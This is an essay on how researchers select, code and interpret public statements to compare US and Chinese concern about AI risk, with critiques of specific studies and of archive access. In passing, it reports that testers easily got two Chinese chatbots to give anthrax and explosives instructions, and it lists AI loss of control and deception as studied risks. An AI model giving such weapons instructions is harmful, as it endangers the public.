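# Comparing National AI Safety Discourse: How Public Statements Are Selected, Coded and Interpreted

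## What a comparison of national AI safety discourse tries to establish

Researchers compare national AI safety discourse to find out how seriously each country takes the dangers of artificial intelligence, based on what people in two or more countries say about those dangers in public. Most of this work concerns the United States and China. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) sets quotations from the two countries side by side, and *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison of laws, standards and company papers.

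Most of the attention goes to extreme AI risks: misuse of AI that kills people on a mass scale, loss of human control over AI systems, or human extinction as a result of either. Writers define this category differently. Wasil and Durgin count AI-enabled biological weapons as an extreme risk. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which a largely Chinese group wrote with foreign contributors, puts loss of control, deception and self-replication under "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" but has a separate heading for misuse and crime. A passage about a terrorist using a chatbot to help carry out a biological attack could fit under either heading, so two researchers can read the same document and report different amounts of concern about extreme risks.

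### Who speaks, and who listens

A public statement is any text or speech open to outsiders, such as a law, a technical standard, a research paper, an interview, testimony to a parliament, an open letter or a company's safety policy. Some come from officials, like Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which included a call to keep AI under human control. Others come from academics. In a 2021 paper, Wen Gao of Peking University and his co-authors warned that a self-improving AI could bring catastrophe unless people prepared countermeasures. Company leaders testify, publish essays and buy advertising. The mix differs by country. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, observes that technology executives often dominate the American policy debate, while in China senior scientists carry more weight and business leaders say less.

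Negotiators are one audience for comparisons of national statements on AI safety. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that before his trip to Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a new US-China dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's word for AI, should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Anyone preparing for such talks has to judge what the other side fears, and much of the available evidence is public text.

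Legislators use the same material to argue with each other. In a House hearing (U.S. Congress, 2025), Representative Krishnamoorthi told colleagues that "China is making an all-out push to dominate AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), treating China as a single actor with a single aim. Ten months later, Senator Bernie Sanders brought American and Chinese researchers together. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported that one of them, Professor Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, called the story of a US-China race inaccurate. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) found members of Congress invoking the race to support very different policies.

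Campaigners and companies use the comparison for their own purposes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, bought a full page of The Washington Post to tell President Trump that America must win "the AI War", with a link to a letter about China's growing capabilities. Some people want governments to make such comparisons themselves. In a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Chang recommended a national centre to monitor rivals' progress in AI through open sources.

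### Four kinds of claim

"China is worried about AI" can mean at least four different things, and they call for different evidence.

An existence claim is a claim that somebody in a country says a given thing. One text is enough to establish it, provided the researcher can show who wrote it, when, and what it says in the original language. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) makes a claim of this kind when it summarises Wasil and Durgin as having found concern about loss of control "expressed" in both countries. Gao's paper alone is enough to refute the view that no senior Chinese scientist has raised the possibility of an AI catastrophe. The negative claim, that nobody in a country says a given thing, is much harder to establish, because a single overlooked text disproves it and a search that finds nothing may only have used the wrong words.

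A prevalence claim is about what share of a population expresses a view. Thirty alarmed professors are three quarters of a population of forty but less than one per cent of a population of four thousand. The researcher therefore has to define the population, such as computer science professors at a country's twenty largest universities, and find a list of its members or their writings. This list is the sampling frame, and anyone missing from it cannot enter the study. The texts the researcher analyses are the corpus, which has to include writing by people who dismiss the risk and people who never mention it. The researcher then codes the corpus by assigning passages to defined categories under written rules, so that "warns of loss of control" means the same thing throughout.

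Collecting only expressions of concern gives a poor picture of opinion, even among well-known figures. Sheehan reports that at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and Bowen Zhou of Shanghai AI Lab argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety, while Gao, who wrote the 2021 warning, described AGI as a distant possibility. A search for expressions of concern would include Yao's and Zhou's remarks but might well miss Gao's.

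Salience is how much weight a speaker gives a risk relative to other aims, not just whether the speaker mentions it. Judging it requires whole documents, because an extract can leave out those other aims. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that superintelligence had some negative aspects and called for caution. In the same speech, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported, he called it almost entirely positive and rejected "globalist" regulation. Quoted alone, the call for caution would badly mislead a reader about his priorities. Chinese texts pose the same problem. Sheehan notes that policy advisers in China often repeat a Communist Party phrase to the effect that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

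Word counts are at best a rough guide to salience. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that a Chinese standard on AI emergencies "only briefly references frontier risks", and in that case the brevity probably does reflect low priority. But the Communist Party's Third Plenum decision of July 2024, a five-yearly blueprint for economic and social policy, also mentioned AI safety in only one clause. Sheehan takes that clause seriously because the document is high-ranking and the clause appears in a list with food safety, biosecurity and disaster relief. Texts are most telling when the speaker accepts a trade-off, such as a later release or a smaller budget for something else.

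A claim of change over time requires measurements from at least two dates, made with the same frame and coding rules. Otherwise an increase in statements may reflect only greater interest in AI. Suppose that 10 of 200 speeches on AI mention loss of control in one year, and 30 of 600 do two years later. The count has tripled, but the share is still five per cent. Sheehan's case for a shift in China rests partly on volume, which ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would have increased anyway. His better evidence is that the texts rose in rank. Language about human control appeared in 2021 in a document from one ministry's expert committee, and in 2023 in an initiative that Xi himself introduced.

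### From a sentence to a nation

Most readers of public statements about AI safety are looking for a national position, a view they can attribute to the country as a whole. The term can mean the government's policy, the private beliefs of its leaders or the balance of expert opinion. To infer a national position from a text, a reader has to accept that the words were said, that the speaker believes them, that the group or government shares the view, and that the view will shape what the country does.

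In an invented example, a professor at a state university tells a conference, "If we build machines cleverer than we are before we can control them, we may not survive it." A newspaper abroad reports that the professor's country fears extinction and will slow its AI programme.

A published statement can misrepresent what the speaker said. A reporter might cut the attribution from a professor's summary of a colleague's argument, or a translator might drop an "if". Leaders' remarks can be distorted in the same way, although they receive more scrutiny. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) sets Bessent's account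 beside a line from Xinhua, in which Xi speaks of keeping AI under human control in general. Both accounts may be accurate, but a researcher who records Bessent's version as Xi's statement attributes an American official's summary to a Chinese leader.

The same difficulty arose in September over vocabulary. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed on the term "super intelligence", as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, and Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quoted China's foreign ministry as saying only that it "respects the US side's wording".

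Even if the quotation is sound, the professor may not believe what it says. The speech might be a bid for research money, a courtesy to foreign guests or a repetition of the official line. The extreme case is preference falsification, which means publicly stating a view one does not hold in private because of social or political pressure. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes a good argument against the idea that such statements are mainly meant to mislead foreigners. Most of the statements it cites are in Chinese, and many come from events with exclusively Chinese audiences. This argument does not rule out domestic motives, since a scientist speaking at home also has superiors and funders.

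Even if the professor is sincere, the government may never have heard of the speech, or may have heard it and disagreed. A professor is not normally entitled to state a government's position. Even an official document may not reflect the leadership's views, and Sheehan describes the 2021 ministry text as soft law that did not necessarily do so. An ambassador's statements are stronger evidence, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #1* reasonably took Ambassador Zhang's references to human control of AI as a sign of government awareness and concern. The World Internet Conference report, with contributors from Alibaba, Huawei and Cambridge among many others, explicitly says that it does not represent the position of any individual, institution or country.

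Predicting a government's conduct from statements about risk is a further step, and people often take it without noticing. A blurb for Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) says that the Chinese government and AI community know the risks and are working on them, and that "International coordination is therefore quite possible." That conclusion needs more support, because a government can fully share the professor's fear and still press ahead because it fears falling behind even more. Concordia AI was more careful about the ambassador's words, adding that the willingness of the Chinese or any other government to act "remains to be seen". Signing a document doesn't settle how a government will act either. China joined the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks in 2023, but the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Sheehan points out that Beijing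 had another reason to sign, to keep a seat in international rule-making.

Uncertainty compounds at each step. To take invented figures, suppose a reader is 95 per cent sure of the professor's words, 80 per cent sure that the professor means them, and then gives even odds that the government agrees and even odds that agreement would change its conduct. The chance that all four are true is 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 19 per cent. A government may also slow down for reasons that no professor has mentioned. If a hundred professors say the same thing, the view is more likely to be common among professors. But if they all face the same pressure to say it, the extra quotations add little evidence that they mean it. The quotations also don't show what the government would do.

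### Why two countries are harder than one

A study of one country can live with a known flaw. If a researcher's search misses half of the worried experts, the count is too low and the report can say so. In a comparison the flaw matters less if it is the same on both sides and a great deal if it is not. Write the share of experts that a study measures as worried as the true share plus an error. The measured gap between countries A and B is then

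(measured A − measured B) = (true A − true B) + (error A − error B).

Errors of equal size in each country's figures cancel when the countries are compared, but unequal errors leave a remainder that looks exactly like a national difference. In practice, errors are often proportional, as when a search finds only a fraction of what is there, and these cancel only partly. The invented figures below assume a thousand experts in each country.

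| Truly worried, A and B | Fraction the search finds, A and B | Found, A and B | What the study would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 and 200 | half and half | 100 and 100 | No difference, which is correct |
| 200 and 200 | half and a tenth | 100 and 20 | A is five times as worried, which is false |
| 200 and 100 | half and half | 100 and 50 | A is twice as worried, which is correct, but the gap in numbers is half its true size |

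The main risk is that two equally worried countries will appear to differ because the study searched their statements unequally, which ordinary research choices can cause. If Sheehan is right about who leads each debate, a study of company leaders alone would include the most outspoken Americans but some of the least outspoken Chinese figures. Language can also skew the comparison. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a count of it includes references to cybersecurity and political censorship as well as runaway AI, while a count of the English word "safety" covers a much narrower range. Chang cites the double meaning as a sign that China understands the link between the two ideas. Sheehan treats it as an ambiguity that a translator has to resolve case by case, which seems safer.

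A comparison may draw on different kinds of documents from each country. Siddiqui and colleagues coded 189 American passages, of which 161 came from the executive branch, and 241 Chinese passages, of which 115 came from companies and 82 from state or party bodies. They acknowledge the imbalance, and they were looking for topics that the two sides could discuss, which doesn't require the data to be as closely matched as a ranking would. But anyone who reused those passages to show that one country worries more than the other would largely be comparing a government with a group of firms.

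## How existing studies chose their countries, speakers and texts

### A search for expressions of concern

Wasil and Durgin began their search for Chinese statements with one phrase, 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence. They added further terms based on what they found, including 生存风险 (existential risk) and 对齐 (alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend). They searched in simplified characters because they wanted statements from mainland China. They say they followed a similar procedure for American statements, but they list no English terms, and they don't name a search engine or database for either country. Another researcher could therefore repeat the Chinese search roughly but could hardly repeat the American one.

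Searching for the first phrase, "artificial general intelligence", selects an unusual group of speakers. A scientist who writes about AGI has probably already taken the idea seriously, while an engineer who considers it a distraction may never use the term. The search can also miss officials with related worries. A minister who promises to keep AI under human control is talking about loss of control, but the search would miss the speech unless it also mentioned AGI by name.

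Wasil and Durgin kept only the statements they found that acknowledged extreme risks or threats to safety and security. They write that their aim was "not to characterize debates about the likelihood or plausibility of such risks". This is selecting on the outcome, which means including only texts that show the thing under study. Their main finding is that experts in both countries have voiced concern about AGI, about systems that escape control and about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. The selection doesn't weaken this finding, which claims only that such concerns have been voiced. But their remark that an "influential minority" of Chinese scholars worry about existential risk is a claim about how common the worry is, and they did not count the other scholars.

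Wasil and Durgin quote Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, comparing AI to nuclear technology and wondering whether humankind would have done better never to discover uranium. *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (Colville, 2026) reports that Zhang said in December 2025 that AI would not match humans for at least another twenty years. The two remarks are compatible, but anyone repeating the search today under the same rule would keep only the first. The rule can also leave out part of an institution's view. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that AGI could escape control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to arise soon. The acknowledgement would qualify for a collection like Wasil and Durgin's, but the ranking might not.

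The study also chose speakers differently in the two countries. In China, it prioritized officials and people at leading universities that advise the government. In the United States, it concentrated on policymakers and on statements made to government bodies, such as testimony to Congress. Seven of the twelve Chinese quotations come from two official documents, and five come from academics. All seven American quotations come from members of Congress, a Senate committee, a federal institute or Senate witnesses. None of the speakers is a professor at an American university, as the one professor among the witnesses, Yoshua Bengio, teaches in Montreal.

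These choices affect the differences that Wasil and Durgin report. They include Chinese worries about AI producing politically forbidden content, and quote a Chinese technical standard on material that violates "core Socialist values". These worries are more everyday than biological weapons or runaway machines, but Wasil and Durgin left similar American worries, such as bias, for future work. Part of the contrast therefore comes from including a broader range of concerns for China than for the United States.

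Wasil and Durgin acknowledge much of this in a list of four limitations. They covered only the discourse among policymakers and the technical experts who inform them. Their method was subjective and intended to illustrate the discourse, not to measure trends in it. They used only public statements, which leaves out private discussions among policymakers. They also warn that the discourse can change quickly, and it did within a year. In 2024 they observed that China had announced no plans for a formal AI safety institute, but in February 2025 Chinese institutions launched what they describe as the country's counterpart to one.

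### A fixed set of documents

Siddiqui and colleagues chose their documents first, then read each one line by line. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Government texts came from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, and from Concordia AI's 2023 report on AI safety in China. For companies, they chose white papers and the technical papers that accompany new models. A government regulation did not have to express alarm to be included, which is a clear advantage over searching for statements of concern. But the advantage is smaller for the Chinese texts, because Concordia AI had already selected some of them for a report about AI safety.

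They explain most of their exclusions, and each has a cost.

| Left out | Reason they give | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Texts from before 2023, with exceptions | To capture current views on generative AI | The exceptions are mainly Chinese, so the Chinese set reaches further back |
| State, provincial and city policies | To keep the two sides comparable and relevant to international cooperation | California's policies, and those of China's main AI centres |
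| International declarations | To study what each country tells its own public | The Bletchley Declaration, a rare text on problems of control that both governments signed |
| Think-tank reports | The same | Advisers' rankings of risks, which may foreshadow policy |
| Court decisions | The same | Evidence of how a country applies its rules |

Leaving out declarations makes sense if the aim is to study what governments tell people at home. That aim is a weak reason to leave out think tanks and courts, which often write for domestic readers. Excluding local policy skews the picture differently in each country. American states have been active in AI legislation, so a national corpus understates American regulation. In China, it omits policies that mainly aim to speed up AI development. The spring 2024 edition of Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* reports that governments in the country's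 three biggest AI hubs had issued such policies on AGI or large models.

Siddiqui and colleagues also made an exception to their rule that government sources should be official. They included two Chinese AI law proposals drafted by scholars, because the proposals had been widely discussed and might influence national policy. The exception affects their results because one of the drafts contains the only Chinese call they found for a new central AI authority, and the two drafts supply much of the Chinese material on licensing powerful models. Siddiqui and colleagues mention no equivalent exception for American scholars.

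Siddiqui and colleagues chose three documents from American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) and thirteen from Chinese companies, explaining that China's industry is spread over more firms. All three American companies publish material on dangerous capabilities. The study's claim that US labs "clearly state" the need to test for such capabilities is therefore based on only these three firms, and including Meta might have made the result less clear.

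The collection date also matters a great deal. Much of the American evidence comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which the Trump administration had rescinded by the time the paper appeared. A Chinese standard for generative AI also changed during the study. One 2024 version mentioned the use of AI to create chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft did not. A researcher who collected only the later draft would have missed this sign of Chinese concern.

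In writing the paper, Siddiqui and colleagues narrowed the selection further by discussing in detail only the topics on which they judged the overlap between the countries to be strong or moderate. Privacy, liability and information disclosure, where they found weak overlap, get little more than a line in a table. That is reasonable for a paper meant to suggest topics for dialogue, but a reader who skips the table will overestimate how much the countries agree. They acknowledge other limits: policies change, documents may not show how officials apply them, and a focus on AI-specific national policy can miss related laws such as China's Personal Information Protection Law.

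### Concordia AI as source and participant

Both teams relied on Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation. Its founder and chief executive, Brian Tse, discusses its work in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. According to the announcement *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, Concordia AI's first report was meant to close a gap in international understanding of Chinese thought and action on AI safety. The May 2024 edition covered research, domestic and international governance, company practice, expert views and public opinion. The latest edition came out on 14 July 2026 with an interactive website, according to the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter. It appeared three days before Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and two months before a Chinese standards committee published a new safety framework, so it covers neither.

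Concordia's rules for selecting research papers are the most explicit in this field. For the spring 2024 edition, its staff collected papers and preprints with a substantial contribution from Chinese authors, released between April 2023 and May 2024. They kept only those on frontier models, meaning the most capable general systems or AI for scientific research. This gave the dataset clear boundaries but excluded many safety papers on smaller models. The loss was greatest in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because much of that work uses small models. Concordia found little interpretability research and rightly named this exclusion as one of the reasons.

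Concordia identified key research groups by looking at the last two or three names on each paper, which usually belong to the senior researchers. A group qualified if one of its members appeared in that position on at least three frontier safety papers. This produced 11 groups, down from 13 in the previous edition, because Concordia had tightened its entry requirement. The number fell even though output had risen from about six papers a month to nearly 15. Concordia removed five groups, merged two and added four.

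"Chinese" research is a loose category here. The list of groups includes Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose safety work came from researchers in the United States. Either inclusion is defensible, but the first depends on defining nationality by location and the second on defining it by ownership.

Concordia's executive summary lists subjects that Chinese experts had recently discussed, including red lines that AI must not cross, minimum funding for safety research and the effect of AI on biosecurity. It shows that some experts discussed these subjects, but gives no figure for those who discussed none of them. Red lines and funding minimums also appear in joint statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists meet. Some of what readers take for Chinese opinion may therefore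 be language that Chinese and foreign scientists worked out together.

Concordia also takes part in the events it describes. The spring 2024 edition reports that Tse shared the first report with people at the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, and that Concordia's staff briefed more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the 2025 World AI Conference reviews the event and mentions the safety forum that Concordia hosted there. Concordia ran another in 2026, with Xue Lan and Bengio among the speakers. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes a risk strategy that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab produced with Concordia.

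Concordia's closeness to the field is probably why its reporting is so detailed, and it doesn't make the reporting false. But an organisation that invites scientists to discuss AI risk, helps a laboratory write a safety framework and then reports growing attention to safety is partly measuring the effects of its own work. Readers could judge the reporting better if each edition marked the events and documents that Concordia had helped bring about.

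The reuse of Concordia's material is a bigger problem for anyone comparing studies. Siddiqui and colleagues took documents from its 2023 report. Four of the five academic quotations in Wasil and Durgin cite a website called Chinese Perspectives on AI Safety, which is also Concordia's. A third compilation cites the same site for an interview. A reader who sees the three agree might take them for independent confirmations, even though they all draw on Concordia. If Concordia overlooked a group of sceptical scientists, later authors who searched its pages would overlook them too.

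### Compilations with a purpose

That third compilation is *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. The memo's stated purpose is to gather remarks by Chinese officials and well-known experts that show a wish to work with other countries on AI. The version updated on 13 October 2026 has thirteen entries, each with a footnote to its source.

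MIRI's memo is a useful and easily checked list of things Chinese speakers have said. Its entries include Xi's call in July 2026 for measures "to forestall loss of control" and a passage from the September 2026 framework about AI that improves itself faster than people can anticipate. But MIRI also writes that China has "consistently" signalled a willingness to engage since 2017. To test that, a researcher would also have to look for refusals and objections, which the memo does not cover. Each update can add new signs of willingness, so the list will tend to grow even if China does not become more willing to engage.

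Nine of the thirteen entries come from diplomatic settings: Davos, the UN Security Council, the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the Bletchley summit, a meeting with President Biden, a panel with Senator Sanders and China's own initiative on global governance. In the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *AI Under Heaven—01*, one of its analysts calls the Shanghai conference a "shopfront" for presenting Chinese products and policies to foreigners. Siddiqui and colleagues excluded international declarations for a similar reason. Their corpus and MIRI's have almost no texts in common, so although both point towards cooperation, they rely on different kinds of evidence.

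The range of speakers is also narrower than thirteen entries might suggest. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences appears in four of them. Another entry presents the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025, as China's own AI safety institute. MIRI cites Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, for the association's leadership. The memo omits that paper's finding that the association's main function was to represent China in international discussions and that it did not appear equipped to test frontier models itself, which affects how much weight the entry should carry.

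Selection can also happen within a single speech. MIRI quotes Xi's remarks on loss of control, but ASPI reports that he endorsed "open source and openness" in the same address. The slogan is vague, but The Wall Street Journal interpreted it as support for releasing AI models for anyone to download. Readers who think such releases make misuse harder to prevent would want to see both passages together.

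*Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues the opposite case. It presents advanced Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat to American national security, and cites at least seven developers with formidable systems that they release openly or sell for less than their American competitors charge. On this account, the Communist Party treats the systems as tools of political control and great-power rivalry. The longest section assesses the systems themselves, so the report differs from MIRI's memo in its evidence as well as its conclusion. Its purpose still guides the choice of material, since an author who sets out to explain a threat has little reason to discuss a Chinese professor's fear of superintelligence at length.

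Someone could easily compile a list of Chinese texts as evidence of a race to AGI. The list could start with the local policies on AGI and add a summit in January 2026 where, Colville reports, senior AI figures from Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba discussed the gap with the United States. Alibaba's Lin Junyang put China's chance of overtaking within three to five years at 20 per cent, but a hostile compiler could quote the ambition to overtake and omit the estimate. Zhang's forecast of at least twenty years to human parity would not fit this list either, nor would the view of Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, that AI will not surpass humans for "a very long time". Both kinds of list are liable to leave out people who expect neither catastrophe nor victory soon.

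Even the same speakers can be cited as evidence for opposing views. MIRI quotes Zeng and Xue Lan as signs that China wants to coordinate. Colville, then at the China Media Project, read their appearances in the *People's Daily* in the winter of 2025–26 as alignment with the Party's plan for an international system centred on China. Both readings fit the quotations. Zeng said countries should slow the race to superintelligence and recommended Xi's governance initiative as the way to do it.

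Sceptical sources also share contributors, since Colville later moved to ASPI and wrote the newsletter that calls the conference a shopfront. They can be selective about the tests they cite as well as the texts. China Media Project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* answers a *Nature* article that praised Chinese AI governance. The organisation's staff had easily persuaded models from DeepSeek and Alibaba to give instructions for making anthrax and explosives, while OpenAI closed their accounts after one such attempt. This is a fair reply to the claim that regulation has made Chinese models safe, but weak evidence about how concerned China is, because a government can worry about a danger and still fail to prevent it. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* describes two stereotypes, that China is indifferent to AI risk and that it has become a convert to safety, and finds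 evidence for each. It argues that a shortage of money for independent safety work explains more than either.

A compiler can avoid much of this by listing every case before looking for the result. The research firm SemiAnalysis did so for nine Chinese AI developers, reviewing 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reported that 31 of these releases had a published safety result for that particular model, and that nine of the 31 had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis did not count general assurances that a company had tested a model.

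The fraction still depends on how models are counted. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not extend a result for a main model to its other sizes and versions. A company that publishes a result only for its flagship and releases nine variants therefore scores one in ten. Partly for this reason, SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies on safety. It also cautioned that failing to find a published result does not prove that nobody ran a test. The study shows that Chinese firms publish little, but there are no matching figures for American companies, so it does not show how much less Chinese firms publish.

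### Which countries get compared

Wasil and Durgin justify studying the United States and China by the size of their AI markets and their shares of the world's leading AI researchers, which were 28 and 26 per cent respectively in 2022. The two countries also produce the great majority of models able to run the most capable autonomous agents. They are sensible places to start for a study of whose decisions could cause or prevent a catastrophe in the near future.

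Wider comparisons tend to add the same few places. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) compares the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Siddiqui and colleagues cite earlier studies that compare the United States with China, or those two with the EU. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and the Gulf states seldom appear in such studies, and African countries hardly at all. Yet more than 120 countries have at least put their names to a text on AI, by co-sponsoring the first UN General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2024.

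A country's small role in AI development does not always justify leaving it out. A study of whether an international agreement could attract wide support needs the views of countries that will mostly use AI systems built elsewhere. Kazakhstan, for example, has a national AI model built by two Chinese companies, but existing studies describe it as a customer and do not cover its views on AI risk.

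Language explains part of the pattern. A researcher who reads only English can cover three of Al-Maamari's four cases, and he acknowledges that translations of Chinese policy may lose legal or cultural meaning. China is the exception because others have already translated so much of the material. Siddiqui and colleagues could read Chinese, and could also use English versions by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, China Law Translate and the scholar Jeffrey Ding, one of their co-authors. Someone adding South Korea would probably start with far fewer translations.

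But India publishes its main national AI policies in English and studies still leave it out, so language can't be the whole explanation. Funders and journals probably care more about the two leading powers, and each new study of them makes the next one easier. Studies always include the EU, by contrast, but usually through a single law available in English, the AI Act. The EU has 24 official languages, and the studies rarely cover what members of the French, Polish or Italian parliaments say about extreme risks in their own languages.

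## Selection bias: where it enters and how large it can be

An expert's opinion about AI risk counts in a study only if the expert voices it and somebody publishes it. The text must then stay online, and the researcher must find it in a search and be able to open it. In many studies it also needs an English translation. Finally, the analyst has to decide to keep it. Each step excludes some opinions, and most don't make it through all of them.

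Selection bias arises when a statement's chance of reaching the dataset depends on what it says or who says it. For example, a worried professor might be three times as likely to appear as an unworried colleague. If every expert instead had the same one in ten chance of appearing, the study would be small but its proportions would be roughly right.

### Speaking and publishing

Experts who think AI could cause a catastrophe have an obvious reason to talk about it, while those who find the idea fanciful usually write about other things. On its own, this makes concern look more common than it is. Fear of superiors or funders can have the opposite effect by keeping worried people quiet. The balance may differ between countries, and it is hard to measure because people who stay silent leave no text to study.

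People also need an occasion to make a public statement. Among the experts Wasil and Durgin quote in their American section, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio were testifying before the Senate Judiciary Committee. Committees choose their witnesses, so testimony partly reflects what the senators wanted to hear about. One prominent speaker can also prompt others. Representative Beyer, whom the same study quotes, said he could not ignore existential risk while thoughtful people such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton worried about it. Counting Hinton and Beyer as two separate signs of concern therefore partly counts Hinton twice.

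Speakers may not control which of their statements are published. *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall* (Brussee, 2026) describes how Chinese officials came to see ordinary public information as a hazard. In 2022 the State Council, China's cabinet, told agencies to guard against leaks through "data aggregation", in which someone learns a secret by combining many harmless documents. Inspectors also grade government websites, and a site fails automatically if it leaks state secrets or provokes serious public criticism. An official therefore has little to gain from posting a frank report on an AI accident.

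Officials can also change a text after publication. The UN human rights office drew on Chinese government websites for a 2022 report on Xinjiang. According to Brussee, the authorities then took several of these sources offline and later restored them without the sensitive passages. This example isn't about AI, and it doesn't show whether Chinese censors mostly suppress worried statements or dismissive ones. Censors would probably allow a general promise to keep AI under human control but not an account of a Chinese system that escaped control.

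### What foreigners can still open

Researchers abroad may be unable to access a published text. The best-known case is the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a database that holds an estimated 95 per cent of all academic literature written in Chinese, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*. In March 2023, research institutions around the world learned that they would lose access to up to four CNKI databases from 1 April, Han reported in the South China Morning Post. The Council on East Asian Libraries' *The Joint Statement on CNKI Suspension* (2023) listed the affected material as theses, conference proceedings, patents and statistics. Most journals stayed available, although a separate copyright problem had already limited access to some.

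Losing the database affected some Chinese scholars more than others. Hermann Aubié of the University of Turku told Times Higher Education that CNKI was perhaps the main place to find good scholars at obscure provincial institutions (*China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'*, 2023). Famous professors in Beijing have other ways to reach foreign readers, such as English-language papers and international conferences. If provincial scholars hold different views on AI risk, closing part of the database changes the apparent balance of Chinese opinion. The librarians also complained that CNKI was deleting the index entries for items it removed, so researchers could not find out what was missing.

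CNKI explained the suspension to customers in its *Notice of Suspension of Partial Services*, citing rules on sending data abroad that had taken effect in September 2022. Press reports soon added a political reason. Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Beijing had restricted several data sources partly because American think-tank studies based on Chinese sources had alarmed senior officials. The Journal named Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and CNAS. One CSET study had used thousands of purchasing records to examine how the Chinese military obtained American-designed AI chips. Schneider and Zhang (2023), in *China's Data Crackdown + ChatGPT Crime*, quote the Journal as saying the wider campaign was meant to secure the party-state's "control over narratives about China".

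The two explanations are compatible, since officials can enforce a data law for political reasons. But the Journal relied on unnamed people for the political explanation. In *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data*, CSET confirmed only that it had received notice of changes to its CNKI access in March. Its spokeswoman told reporters that CSET did not know what had triggered the curbs.

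Access returned in stages. In Hong Kong, Lingnan University Library (2023) had the thesis databases back by July 2023. The University of California did not regain access until spring 2024, according to California Digital Library's *Access Restored to CNKI Resources* (2024), and Stanford Libraries' *Chinese electronic resources* reports that theses, proceedings and statistics are available again. In April 2024, some journal articles still could not be found or downloaded because of the copyright review. A guide that Japan's National Diet Library updated on 29 September 2026 says CNKI is free to search but charges for full texts. For most researchers the obstacle now seems to be the subscription price, though the guide focuses on journals and newspapers and doesn't show whether every thesis has returned.

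The interruption can still distort studies of change over time. A foreign researcher who counted Chinese theses on AI safety in late 2023 and again in late 2024 might report a surge of interest when the count had risen because a subscription was restored.

Government documents can be harder to reach than academic ones. In November 2025 Brussee tried to load all 13,508 official Chinese government websites through home internet connections in 14 countries and territories, with three 15-second attempts per site. He could load 91.3 per cent from Shanghai, about two thirds from Hong Kong and Taiwan, and fewer than half from anywhere else. Most failures were time-outs, which he attributes mainly to poor connections deep inside China. He estimates that about 10 per cent of the sites deliberately block foreign visitors.

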